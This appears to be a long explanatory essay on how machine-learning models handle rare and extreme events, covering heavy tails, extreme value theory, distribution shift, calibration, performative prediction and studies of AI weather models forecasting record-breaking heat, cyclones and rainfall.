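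By the same reasoning, larger models should narrow the gap on rare kinds of case that appear in the training data, because they have more room to memorise them. But Wessel and colleagues' wind forecasts showed that flexibility alone is not enough. King and Zeng, writing long before today's very large networks, expected neural networks to suffer more from rare-event bias than simpler models because they have more parameters to estimate.

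### Heavy tails

Scarcity does the most damage when a few huge values determine the total, as with wealth in Taleb's example. Statisticians call such quantities heavy-tailed. Suppose that the smallest flood causes damage of 1, and that the chance of damage above $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = x^{-1.1} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1$$

The true mean damage per flood is 11. More than half of it comes from the 0.1% of floods that cause damage above 534. A record of 1,000 floods has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and the average damage in a record without them is typically about 5.

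In about 91% of records of this length, the sample mean falls below the true mean. In the rest, it is often far too high because of one or two enormous floods. A model trained on squared error forecasts the mean, so it will usually underestimate damage of this kind. Testing it on held-out floods may not reveal the problem, because the held-out data will probably lack the largest floods too.

More data improve the estimate of this mean very slowly. Halving its typical error takes about 2,000 times as many cases, compared with four times as many for an estimated frequency. If the exponent in the formula were 1 instead of 1.1, the mean would be infinite, and the sample mean would never converge, however long the record.

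### Extrapolating beyond the record

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the chance of events larger than any in the data. Its central result resembles the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent values tend to follow a bell curve. Under certain conditions, the maximum of many values follows a distribution of the form

$$P(\text{maximum} \le z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

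The parameter $\mu$ sets the location of the distribution, $\sigma$ sets its spread and $\xi$ sets the shape of its tail. The tail is heavy if $\xi$ is positive, and the maximum has an upper limit if $\xi$ is negative. At $\xi = 0$ the formula takes the limiting form $\exp\{-e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma}\}$. A town with 40 years of records can take the highest river level of each year, fit the three parameters to those 40 values, and calculate the level that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year.

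This calculation depends heavily on $\xi$, which is hard to estimate from 40 values. The table shows the results for a river with $\mu = 3$ m and $\sigma = 0.5$ m.

| Shape $\xi$ | Level with a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.9 m | 4.5 m | 4.9 m |
| 0 | 4.1 m | 5.3 m | 6.5 m |
| 0.2 | 4.4 m | 6.8 m | 10.5 m |

The three shapes differ by only half a metre for levels that occur about once a decade, but by more than five metres for the 1-in-1,000 level. A small error in $\xi$ could therefore lead the town to build a flood wall that is much too high or much too low.

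The theory also assumes that the values from which each maximum is taken are independent or only weakly dependent, that they share one distribution, and that each year contains enough of them for the formula to be a good approximation. A warming climate violates the assumption of a single distribution. The extrapolation can also fail if a new mechanism takes over at high levels, such as a dam breaking. Even when every assumption holds, the basic method estimates how often extreme floods occur but doesn't predict when.

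### Extremes missing from the data

A forecasting model has to link particular inputs to extreme outcomes, which is harder still when the training data contain no extremes. Chang and Sapsis (2025) prove in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* that when the training data contain no extremes and the model's net error is larger on extremes than on all other cases, the distribution of its outputs must differ from the true distribution by at least the gap between the two net errors. Net error weights each case by its probability and lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out. They measure the difference between the distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

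The second condition assumes that the model is worse on extremes, which is much of what critics want to prove. The theorem doesn't show that every model trained without extremes must fail on them, because a model that happened to extrapolate correctly would not meet the condition.

Chang and Sapsis illustrate the condition with a straight line. In the river example, suppose that rainfall varies evenly between 0 and 1 and that damage rises with it in a straight line. In the wettest 1% of cases, the river overflows and causes extra damage, which climbs along a curve to 100. If the training data contain none of these cases, a straight line can fit every past case perfectly. It will underestimate the damage from a flood by up to 100, although its error averaged over all cases is only 0.33.

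Changing the loss can't fix this. The line has no error on any training case, so it remains the best line however the developer weights those cases. A more flexible model could fit the past perfectly whether it predicted the extra damage, none of it, or ten times as much. If the data do contain a few floods, giving them more weight can make the model fit them better, but it also makes the forecasts depend more on the peculiarities of those floods.

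Chang and Sapsis therefore add information from outside the training data. They trained a model to turn coarse maps of rainfall over the United States into detailed ones, using half a year of paired maps, and tested it on 25 years. A model trained on squared error alone missed the highest rainfall peaks. They then added a term to the loss that pushed the model's distribution of daily peaks towards the true distribution over all 25 years. The new model matched the tail of that distribution closely. But the added term covered only how often extreme rain occurs, not when or where, and the model sometimes put extreme rain in the wrong place or on a day that had none. Its typical error rose by 8% overall and by 9% to 10% on the days with the highest peaks.

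The researchers knew the true distribution in this test, but a developer facing unprecedented events usually would not. They warn that if the supplied tail is wrong, the model's extremes can be wrong in the same way.

In a separate experiment, they trained a generative model on half a year, 2.5 years, 10 years and 25 years of detailed rainfall maps, using similar training procedures each time. The tail of the generated rainfall became heavier as the record grew. With all 25 years, the tail eventually fell off at the same rate as the real one, even though the loss had no extra term for extremes.

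## What happens to a model's accuracy when the world changes?

A model's overall accuracy can fall even if the model is as good as ever on each kind of case. Suppose the town has a model that predicts each day whether the river will rise. The model is right on 95% of type A days, when rain feeds the river, and on 60% of type B days, when melting snow does. Nine days in ten used to be type A, so its accuracy was

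$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%$$

After a run of snowy winters, half the days are type B, and accuracy drops to

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 77.5\%$$

The 14-point drop comes entirely from the new mix of days, so this is covariate shift. It is also an example of how neglecting rare cases can cause failures under shift, since the model's weakness on snowmelt days had little effect on its overall accuracy while those days were rare.

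### Weighting the past to match the future

If the developer knows the new mix, they can correct for it with the old data. They weight each past case $x$ by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,\ell\,]$$

Each type A day gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each type B day gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. With these weights, the model's accuracy on the old test data is 77.5%, so the developer can see the problem before the snowy winters arrive. Using the same weights in training makes snowmelt days count as half of all cases.

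Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the average. In this example, 1,000 weighted days give an estimate about as noisy as 360 equally weighted ones. Weighting may also be unnecessary. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that ordinary training on the logarithmic score has essentially the best worst-case guarantee of any method when only the mix of inputs changes and the model is flexible enough to express the true link between input and outcome.

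Weighting fails for inputs that never occurred in the old data, because their old frequency is zero and the ratio of new to old frequency is undefined. Suppose a new dam upstream releases water on 10% of days, and the other days split evenly between rain and snowmelt. The model's accuracy could be anywhere between about 70% and 80%, depending on how well it predicts on release days, and reweighting the old days cannot narrow that range. Weather models face the same problem when a warming climate produces conditions missing from their training data.

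### When the same input leads to a different outcome

Weighting does not correct for concept shift either. Suppose the town upstream paves its fields, and the outcome reverses on a random 30% of type A days. The model's accuracy on type A days falls from 95% to 68%, and its overall accuracy under the original mix falls from 91.5% to 67.2%. The mix of inputs has not changed, so every weight equals 1, and the weighted test still gives 91.5%. The developer needs new outcomes to discover the drop in accuracy.

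Concept shift is a common problem with tabular data, such as the records that banks, hospitals and governments keep in rows and columns. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps. Eligibility rules differ between states, so households in different states can have identical entries in the table but different outcomes.

Often the cause is a missing column. Suppose the town records rainfall but not whether the ground is frozen. After 40 mm of rain, the chance of a flood is 80% on frozen ground and 10% otherwise. If the ground is frozen on 10% of such days, the overall chance is

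$$0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 17\%$$

If the ground is frozen on 40% of them, the chance is 38%. Frozen ground responds to rain as before, but for a model whose only input is rainfall, the change is concept shift. If the town starts recording whether the ground is frozen and adds this to the model's inputs, the change becomes covariate shift, and weighting works again.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which a hidden variable affects both the input and the outcome. The outcome rose with the input within each environment, but the hidden variable differed so much between environments that a straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped downward. Three methods designed for distribution shift made a similar mistake. Adding information helped, as it did with missing floods. Summary statistics for each environment recovered the right direction, and a column related to the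 hidden variable improved the predictions further. Reddy and colleagues also report that such hidden variables are common in real tabular benchmarks.

### Accuracy on the line

Many image models follow a more encouraging pattern than these examples. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar data (held-out images from the training distribution) against their accuracy on shifted data from elsewhere.

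On many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on a newly collected version of it. It accounted for 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images, although the training images dated from 2002–2013 and the shifted ones from 2016–2018.

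Accuracy still fell under shift, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. With a slope of 0.7, as in one simulation, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would have 87.5% on shifted data, and one with 99% would have 94.8%. In experiments on small photographs, models stayed on the line relating the two accuracies when their size, length of training or amount of training data changed. This is evidence against the critics, because better average performance on familiar data usually brings better performance on shifted data too.

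Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines arise. Imagine two clouds of points, one for each label, in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. A shift in a random direction will almost certainly move the clouds nearly parallel to the boundary, so few points cross it. Accuracy falls because the clouds also move closer together or spread out, which affects every classifier in a similar way. In symbols, if the distance between the centres is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, then

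$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})$$

The argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to whatever the classifiers rely on.

The same study found exceptions. Some models for detecting tumours in tissue images had 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, but at a new hospital their accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The relation was also weak when the researchers added random noise to small photographs. The line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

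### Cows on grass and camels on sand

A model can lose accuracy when the world changes if it has learned to rely on coincidental cues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* explains that if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a model can learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal.

Suppose 95% of the animals in the training photographs stand on their usual ground. A model that uses only the ground is right on 95% of those photographs, while a model that uses only the animal's shape would be right 90% of the time anywhere. Ordinary training therefore selects the ground model. In a country where only 20% of the animals stand on their usual ground, that model's accuracy falls to 20%, while the shape model's stays at 90%.

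Models may rely on the ground in an image even when the object's shape alone would be enough to classify it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces this to two features of training in simple classifiers. First, training tends to favour a wider gap between the two groups of examples, and using the ground as well as the shape can widen that gap. Second, classifiers learn to use the ground early in training because it usually agrees with the label, and they may take extremely long to unlearn it.

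In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found the opposite of accuracy on the line in several real datasets: models that were more accurate on familiar data were sometimes less accurate on shifted data. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this pattern because they tested too narrow a selection of models. They warn that developers who focus only on accuracy on familiar data may eventually reduce accuracy on shifted data.

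Memorising wrong labels can also harm a model's accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label, then tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. When the models had fitted every wrong label in the training data, those that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on the shifted data. When the labels were correct, or training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong ones, accuracy on the two kinds of data rose together, as it usually does.

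Evidence from tabular data suggests that removing every input that doesn't cause the outcome can make a model less accurate. Reddy and colleagues cite a study by Nastl and Hardt of 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used all the available columns did better on both familiar and shifted data than models restricted to likely causes. A column that doesn't cause the outcome can still carry information about a hidden variable. Whether an input helps or harms accuracy depends on whether its link to the outcome holds in the new setting, which may not be clear from the training data alone.

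### Averages that hide reversals

Accuracy on the line can hold overall but fail for much of the shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across the models, familiar and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. But within a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the fifth collection, the correlation was −0.60.

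Two imaginary models show how this can happen:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on 77% of the shifted data | 72% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the other 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy on all the shifted data | 66.9% | 72.3% |

Model 2 does better overall because it does much better on the smaller group and only slightly worse on the larger one. A developer who looks only at the bottom row would choose Model 2, even though it does worse on the group that contains most of the cases.

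Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset by searching for images on which better models did worse. To guard against merely selecting chance errors, they used some models for the search and different ones to measure the correlation. The reversal remained, though at a different strength, when the two groups of models had different designs. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the method had not simply picked out the hardest images.

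The largest reversed subset made up 6% of the shifted data for a dataset of sketched objects, 25% for photographs from wildlife cameras and about half for online comments. When the researchers tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, without training them on these datasets, the correlation stayed positive. The researchers caution that these models may have seen the public test images before, or that both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to them.

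In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi makes the strong claim that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. This can happen, but it is not the typical case. The study counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal, which allows many exceptions, and a correlation does not show how much accuracy patients lose. The researchers' wording also became more cautious. Their preprint called the positive relation "often" an artefact of averaging, while Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the published abstract that it "can be" one.

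Researchers also disagree about what the benchmarks measure. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, another paper by Salaudeen with different co-authors, argues that accuracy on the line appears on many benchmarks because they leave out the shifts that make coincidental cues harmful. If so, the thousands of models on the line show that many shifts are benign, but we can't infer from them that the next shift will be benign too.

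Current evidence suggests that models that are more accurate on familiar data often do better on average after a shift. This pattern can fail when the shift makes a cue that the models use unreliable, and accuracy on familiar data is of little use for predicting how a model will do on particular groups of cases.

Developers want to know which situation they are in without waiting for new outcomes. One method estimates accuracy after a shift from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) shows that these estimates are almost perfect without coincidental cues but diverge from the true accuracy when such cues are present. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimation methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods did well on artificial damage such as blur and noise but generally failed on natural shifts.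 For now, developers usually need labelled cases from the new setting to measure accuracy there. They can also use training methods designed for shift, but these have their own drawbacks.

### Confident about the unfamiliar

A fall in accuracy does less harm if the model also becomes less confident, because users can then treat its answers with more caution. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested whether confidence falls with accuracy when a model is given new varieties of a familiar category.

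The researchers trained image models to recognise broad categories, such as "dog", using only some of the subtypes in each category, such as particular breeds. They then tested the models on new images of those subtypes and on images of subtypes left out of training. Every test image belonged to one of the broad categories the models had been trained to recognise. The researchers used up to five model designs on each dataset and defined a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the category it chose.

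| Dataset | Subtypes in training | Subtypes kept out | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 60 | 40 | 34.8–39.9 | 7.2–12.4 |
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 383 | 3,872 | 29.4–34.0 | 8.6–11.3 |
| BREEDS, two tasks | 34 and 52 | 34 and 52 | 28.7–38.6 | 7.3–16.2 |
| iNaturalist, plants and animals | 3,427 | 3,427 | 7.4–12.8 | 2.0–4.3 |

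On the first three datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points, while confidence fell by only 7 to 16. One ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 91% on images of familiar subtypes to 61% on unfamiliar ones, while its average confidence fell from 93% to 82%.

To test whether any loss of accuracy would have had this effect, the researchers damaged the images of familiar subtypes with noise, blur and other distortions until one of the models lost as much accuracy as it had on the new subtypes. Its confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the damaged images, compared with 9.9 points on the new subtypes.

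Standard fixes helped only partly. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a single number, which the developer chooses using held-out data. When Su and colleagues chose that number using familiar subtypes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 2.5 to 1.4 points for familiar subtypes, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 for new ones. They also tried to detect new subtypes by flagging images on which the model had low confidence. On ImageNet and the two BREEDS tasks, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images caught only 12% to 16% of the new ones.

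Calibration on new subtypes held up better when the training data was more varied. Predictions for dogs, which had 117 subtypes in training, stayed well calibrated, while categories with few subtypes tended to produce the most overconfidence. In a controlled test, the researchers spread the same number of images per category over four subtypes instead of one, and calibration error on new subtypes rose by 23 points rather than 31. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore benefit from covering more subtypes, even with fewer examples of each.

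The main results come from models trained from scratch. Starting from a model already trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes reduced the increase in calibration error from 19.2 to 12.8 points but did not eliminate it. Su and colleagues did not test language models or tabular data.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In all these examples, the world changes independently of the model. A forecast can also cause the change. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction. They write the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ as

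$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases $z$ that results when people use the model. In ordinary training, the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. Here, changing the model also changes the data.

Suppose the true probability of default is $0.1 + 0.5p$ when the bank forecasts $p$. A forecast of 10% then leads to defaults in 15% of cases. If the bank retrains on the new data and forecasts 15%, the default rate rises to 17.5%, and further retraining moves it towards 20%. At 20% the forecast matches the outcome it produces, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is suitably smooth and curved and the data respond weakly enough to the forecasts. Here, that means one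 extra percentage point in the forecast must add less than one point to the true risk.

A stable model may not have the lowest possible loss. The stable forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Forecasting 0% would be too low, but it would cut the default rate to 10% and the score to 0.10. For a riskier borrower, whose chance of default is $0.4 + 0.5p$ when the forecast is $p$, the stable forecast is 80%, again with a score of 0.16. Forecasting certain default gives the lowest score, 0.10, but pushes the default rate to 90%. Forecasting 0% would keep the default rate at 40% but give a score of 0.40. A system that minimised this loss while accounting for its own influence would therefore drive the riskier borrower towards default, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict.

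Forecasts can also lead people to prevent the events they predict. Suppose the town opens a relief channel after every flood warning, and the channel always works. The records will then show dangerous weather followed by no flood, and a system retrained on them will predict no flood in such weather and stop issuing warnings. Recording when the channel was open would reveal the problem, but the new records would still contain no example of what happens in dangerous weather when the channel stays shut.

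## Can AI weather models forecast events beyond their training data?

AI weather models can forecast some events more extreme than any in their training data for the same location. They seem to do this mainly when similar events have happened in other parts of the world. In the largest test on record-breaking weather, however, a physics-based model did better than the AI models, and it is not yet clear whether newer AI models match it.

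Weather suits this question better than most subjects. AI weather models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model and provides about four decades of global data. Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and, unlike the bank's forecasts of default, a weather forecast can't change the outcome.

AI weather models can be compared with physics-based models, whose equations should hold in unprecedented conditions as well as ordinary ones. Physics-based models also have faults, because they must approximate processes too small for their grids, such as the rising air in a thunderstorm. But if both kinds of model miss an event, it may have been hard to predict, whereas if only the AI models miss it, the way they learn is a more likely cause.

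### Heat, cold and wind records

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They used the records described earlier, which were values outside the 1979–2017 range for their grid cell and calendar month. These records, all on land outside Antarctica, included 53,345 wind records in 2020 as well as the heat and cold records.

They compared GraphCast and two Chinese AI models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. All four produce point forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind more accurately at nearly all of them. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest a few days ahead, when forecasting should be easiest, and shrank beyond five days.

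The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts for the records that occurred were too mild. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES slightly underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but its errors on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so agreement among several of them is only weak evidence that no record is coming.

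The result held in 2018, in different seasons and climate zones, and when the researchers compared each day with the 31 days around it in earlier years rather than with the calendar month. Testing models only on records that occurred can favour one that predicts extremes too often, so the researchers also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record. HRES was still more accurate in those cases.

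The study covers only two test years, tests no probabilistic models, and leaves out rainfall, for which ERA5 has large regional biases. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 was trained on data through 2019, so some of the 2020 "records" may have been within its training range. That should have helped GraphCast, so it doesn't weaken the finding that HRES was better.

GraphCast's developers fine-tuned its operational version on ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather from 2016 to 2021. These data include the record-breaking events on which Zhang and colleagues tested it, yet it still did worse than HRES. A lack of such events in the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation for that version's results.

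### Training without strong cyclones

Record-breaking weather may be hard to predict for reasons other than its novelty. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of novelty by removing strong cyclones from a model's training data and testing whether the model could still predict them. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event too rare to appear in the record.

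The researchers used FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every global snapshot from 1979–2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to Category 3 to 5 cyclones in ERA5. This removed about a quarter of the data. To check whether having less data was harmful in itself, they trained another version without a random quarter of the snapshots but with all the strong cyclones. Two more versions each lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin.

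They trained each version five times from different random starting parameters and tested it on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, defined here as a pressure below 970 hPa.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Intensified fairly accurately, though somewhat too weakly |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About as good as with all the data |
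| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | Pressure in that basin fell well below 970 hPa for many storms, but accuracy was lower than with all the data |

Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023, shows the difference. The researchers made 255 forecasts with each version, running its five trained models from 51 slightly different starting conditions. When the models were trained on all the data, or with a random quarter removed, almost every forecast reached Category 5, about a day late. When they were trained without strong cyclones, every forecast showed the storm weakening at first, and pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. In an article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues put the storm's pressure in ERA5 at 960 hPa. Someone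 relying on the forecast would have expected a much weaker storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

The version trained without strong cyclones did even worse when it started from a storm that was already strong, predicting that the storm would weaken towards the range in its training data. But it was about as accurate as the full version on global weather, the tracks of the Category 5 cyclones and the strength of weaker ones, so a developer who checked only average accuracy would have missed the failure.

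The model's training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them, but those storms did not help it forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and those with very low pressure have very strong winds. Storms in the middle latitudes form differently, and their pressure and wind are much less closely linked. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, because they work in the same way. An AI model may therefore be able to predict an extreme that is new to a region if it has trained on the same kind of event elsewhere.

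All the versions of FourCastNet had the same design and training procedure, so the experiment is strong evidence that the contents of the training data matter. But it covers only one kind of extreme and one fairly old model, and Sun and colleagues can only speculate that the result applies to newer ones. They also ruled out the violation of a basic physical balance between pressure and wind as an explanation for the result. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near a cyclone's centre, but the version trained on all the data did so about as badly as the one trained without strong cyclones.

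### Twice the old record in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, killing five people and causing about $3 billion in insured losses. Over an area 100 km across, the rain averaged 60 mm in 12 hours according to ERA5, while the most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33 mm. Some AI models still predicted the rain well. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 mm and were within about 12 hours on its timing. Even eight days ahead, GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm.

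The researchers consider two explanations. A model might extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai to a stronger one. Or it might use what it learned from equally strong storms in other regions, which they call "translocation". The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that brought at least as much rain as the Dubai storm.

To find out which explanation was right, the researchers changed the training data again. They capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours, left Dubai's own records unchanged, and trained GraphCast a little further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm. The cap should have made little difference if GraphCast had been extrapolating from Dubai's weaker storms. The model still predicted the storm's winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy hardly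 changed.

The test shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on what it had learned about rain elsewhere. But capping the rain is a harsher change than removing the storms, because it falsely taught the model that such storms never bring much more than 30 mm. Some drop in the forecast rainfall was therefore to be expected. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without those storms would have been a cleaner test, but it was too expensive.

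FourCastNet failed to forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, while GraphCast succeeded with the Dubai storm. These results are compatible if a model's training data must include a comparable event from somewhere in the world. The Dubai storm had precedents in other regions, whereas that version of FourCastNet had trained without the strongest cyclones from any region.

The heat records in Zhang and colleagues' study are harder to reconcile with this account, because they are also local. A place can break its March record at a temperature that it reaches every June and that other places reach even more often. If AI models could always apply what they had learned elsewhere, they should have forecast many of those records well. Translocation therefore seems to work only for some events.

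ECMWF's physics-based model also predicted the Dubai storm quite accurately, so AI's success there was not an advantage over physics-based forecasting. AI models had an advantage during Hong Kong's record rain of August 2025. According to *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025), both kinds of model predicted a band of rain along the coast up to a week ahead, but only the AI models predicted roughly the right amount. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted less than 100 mm a day near the city, mostly 50–70 mm, which was far too low. The AI forecasts helped the weather service warn the public early.

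### Extremes within the range of the data

Most extreme weather stays within the range of past records, and AI models have forecast it much better than record-breaking events. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found AI models competitive with physics-based models on extremes, although their advantage is smaller than for average weather. The table summarises the main patterns.

| Type of weather | Where AI models usually do better | Where physics-based models usually do better |
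|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold | Tropics, summer heat, short to medium range | High latitudes, and many land areas at longer lead times |
| Strong wind | Accuracy cell by cell in some regions | Peak winds in storms |
| Heavy rain | High-resolution forecasts, location of the heaviest rain | Very large amounts, when the AI model gives a point forecast |
| Tropical cyclones | Track | Intensity |
| Record-breaking events | Timing and location in some cases | How often records fall, and by how much |

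The evidence in the last row is limited because only a handful of the 73 studies deal explicitly with record-breaking events, and most of those examine a single event. During the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which broke national records, for example, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual places but less accurate over the region and period as a whole. However, HRES was worse at predicting the sharp drop in temperature after the peak.

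Relying on typical patterns can even help models forecast a record-breaking event. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. Researchers who studied the event suggest that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move. But the AI models did not reproduce the unusual part, the extreme temperature contrast across the front.

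*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did, but did worse than them on the few storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Rainfall forecasts can also be too moderate when the rain breaks no records. *MAUSAM* (2025) compared AI forecasts for the 2022 monsoon with measurements from India's weather service. In all four regions studied, the models predicted too few days with more than 50 mm of rain and too much light to moderate rain.

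Studies may also disagree because they compare forecasts with different records of what happened. Many use ERA5, which favours AI models because they were trained on it. Messori and colleagues cite a study in which the results for cyclone intensity depended on whether the researchers used ERA5 or specialists' estimates of each storm. In another, AI models that did well when compared with ERA5 had no advantage when compared with measurements from weather stations.

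### Is the loss or the data to blame?

AI weather models could underestimate record-breaking events because of their loss function or their training data. A model trained on squared error predicts the mean of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the worst of them. A model trained only on temperatures up to 40°C may also have no basis for predicting 45°C.

The steady growth of error with the size of the record doesn't settle the question. Suppose that temperature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that forecasts and outcomes together follow bell curves, and that a model correctly predicts the mean for each situation. Let $e$ be its average squared error. On days when the temperature turns out to be $y$, its forecasts differ from the outcome by an average of

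$$\text{bias} = -e\,y$$

The bias is proportional to $y$, even though the model has unlimited data and no cap. A physics-based forecast that varies as much as real weather has a bias of only $-\tfrac{1}{2}e\,y$ if its average squared error is the same. With $e = 0.1$, the AI model would underestimate a day four standard deviations above the mean by an average of 0.4 standard deviations, and the physics-based model would underestimate it by 0.2. Forecasting the mean would therefore produce a pattern much like the one Zhang and colleagues found. A hard cap would be more severe, because each extra degree above the cap would add a full degree to the error.

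However, forecasting the mean can't easily explain all their results. If a model correctly predicts the mean and uses the information available to its rival, it should have the lowest squared error on cases selected using only the forecasts. But HRES was more accurate than the operational GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record, which suggests that GraphCast had not learned the correct mean for such weather.

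The two studies by Sun and colleagues support both explanations. In the cyclone experiment, changing the training data made a large difference while the loss stayed the same. In the heavy rain study, GraphCast also underestimated extremes within its training range. Among storms similar to the one in Dubai, the five with the heaviest rain in 2020–2023 each brought about 90–100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30–60 mm, although its training data included a storm of this kind with 126 mm. The rarity of such storms and the blurring of small features can explain these errors, but a lack of sufficiently extreme examples can't.

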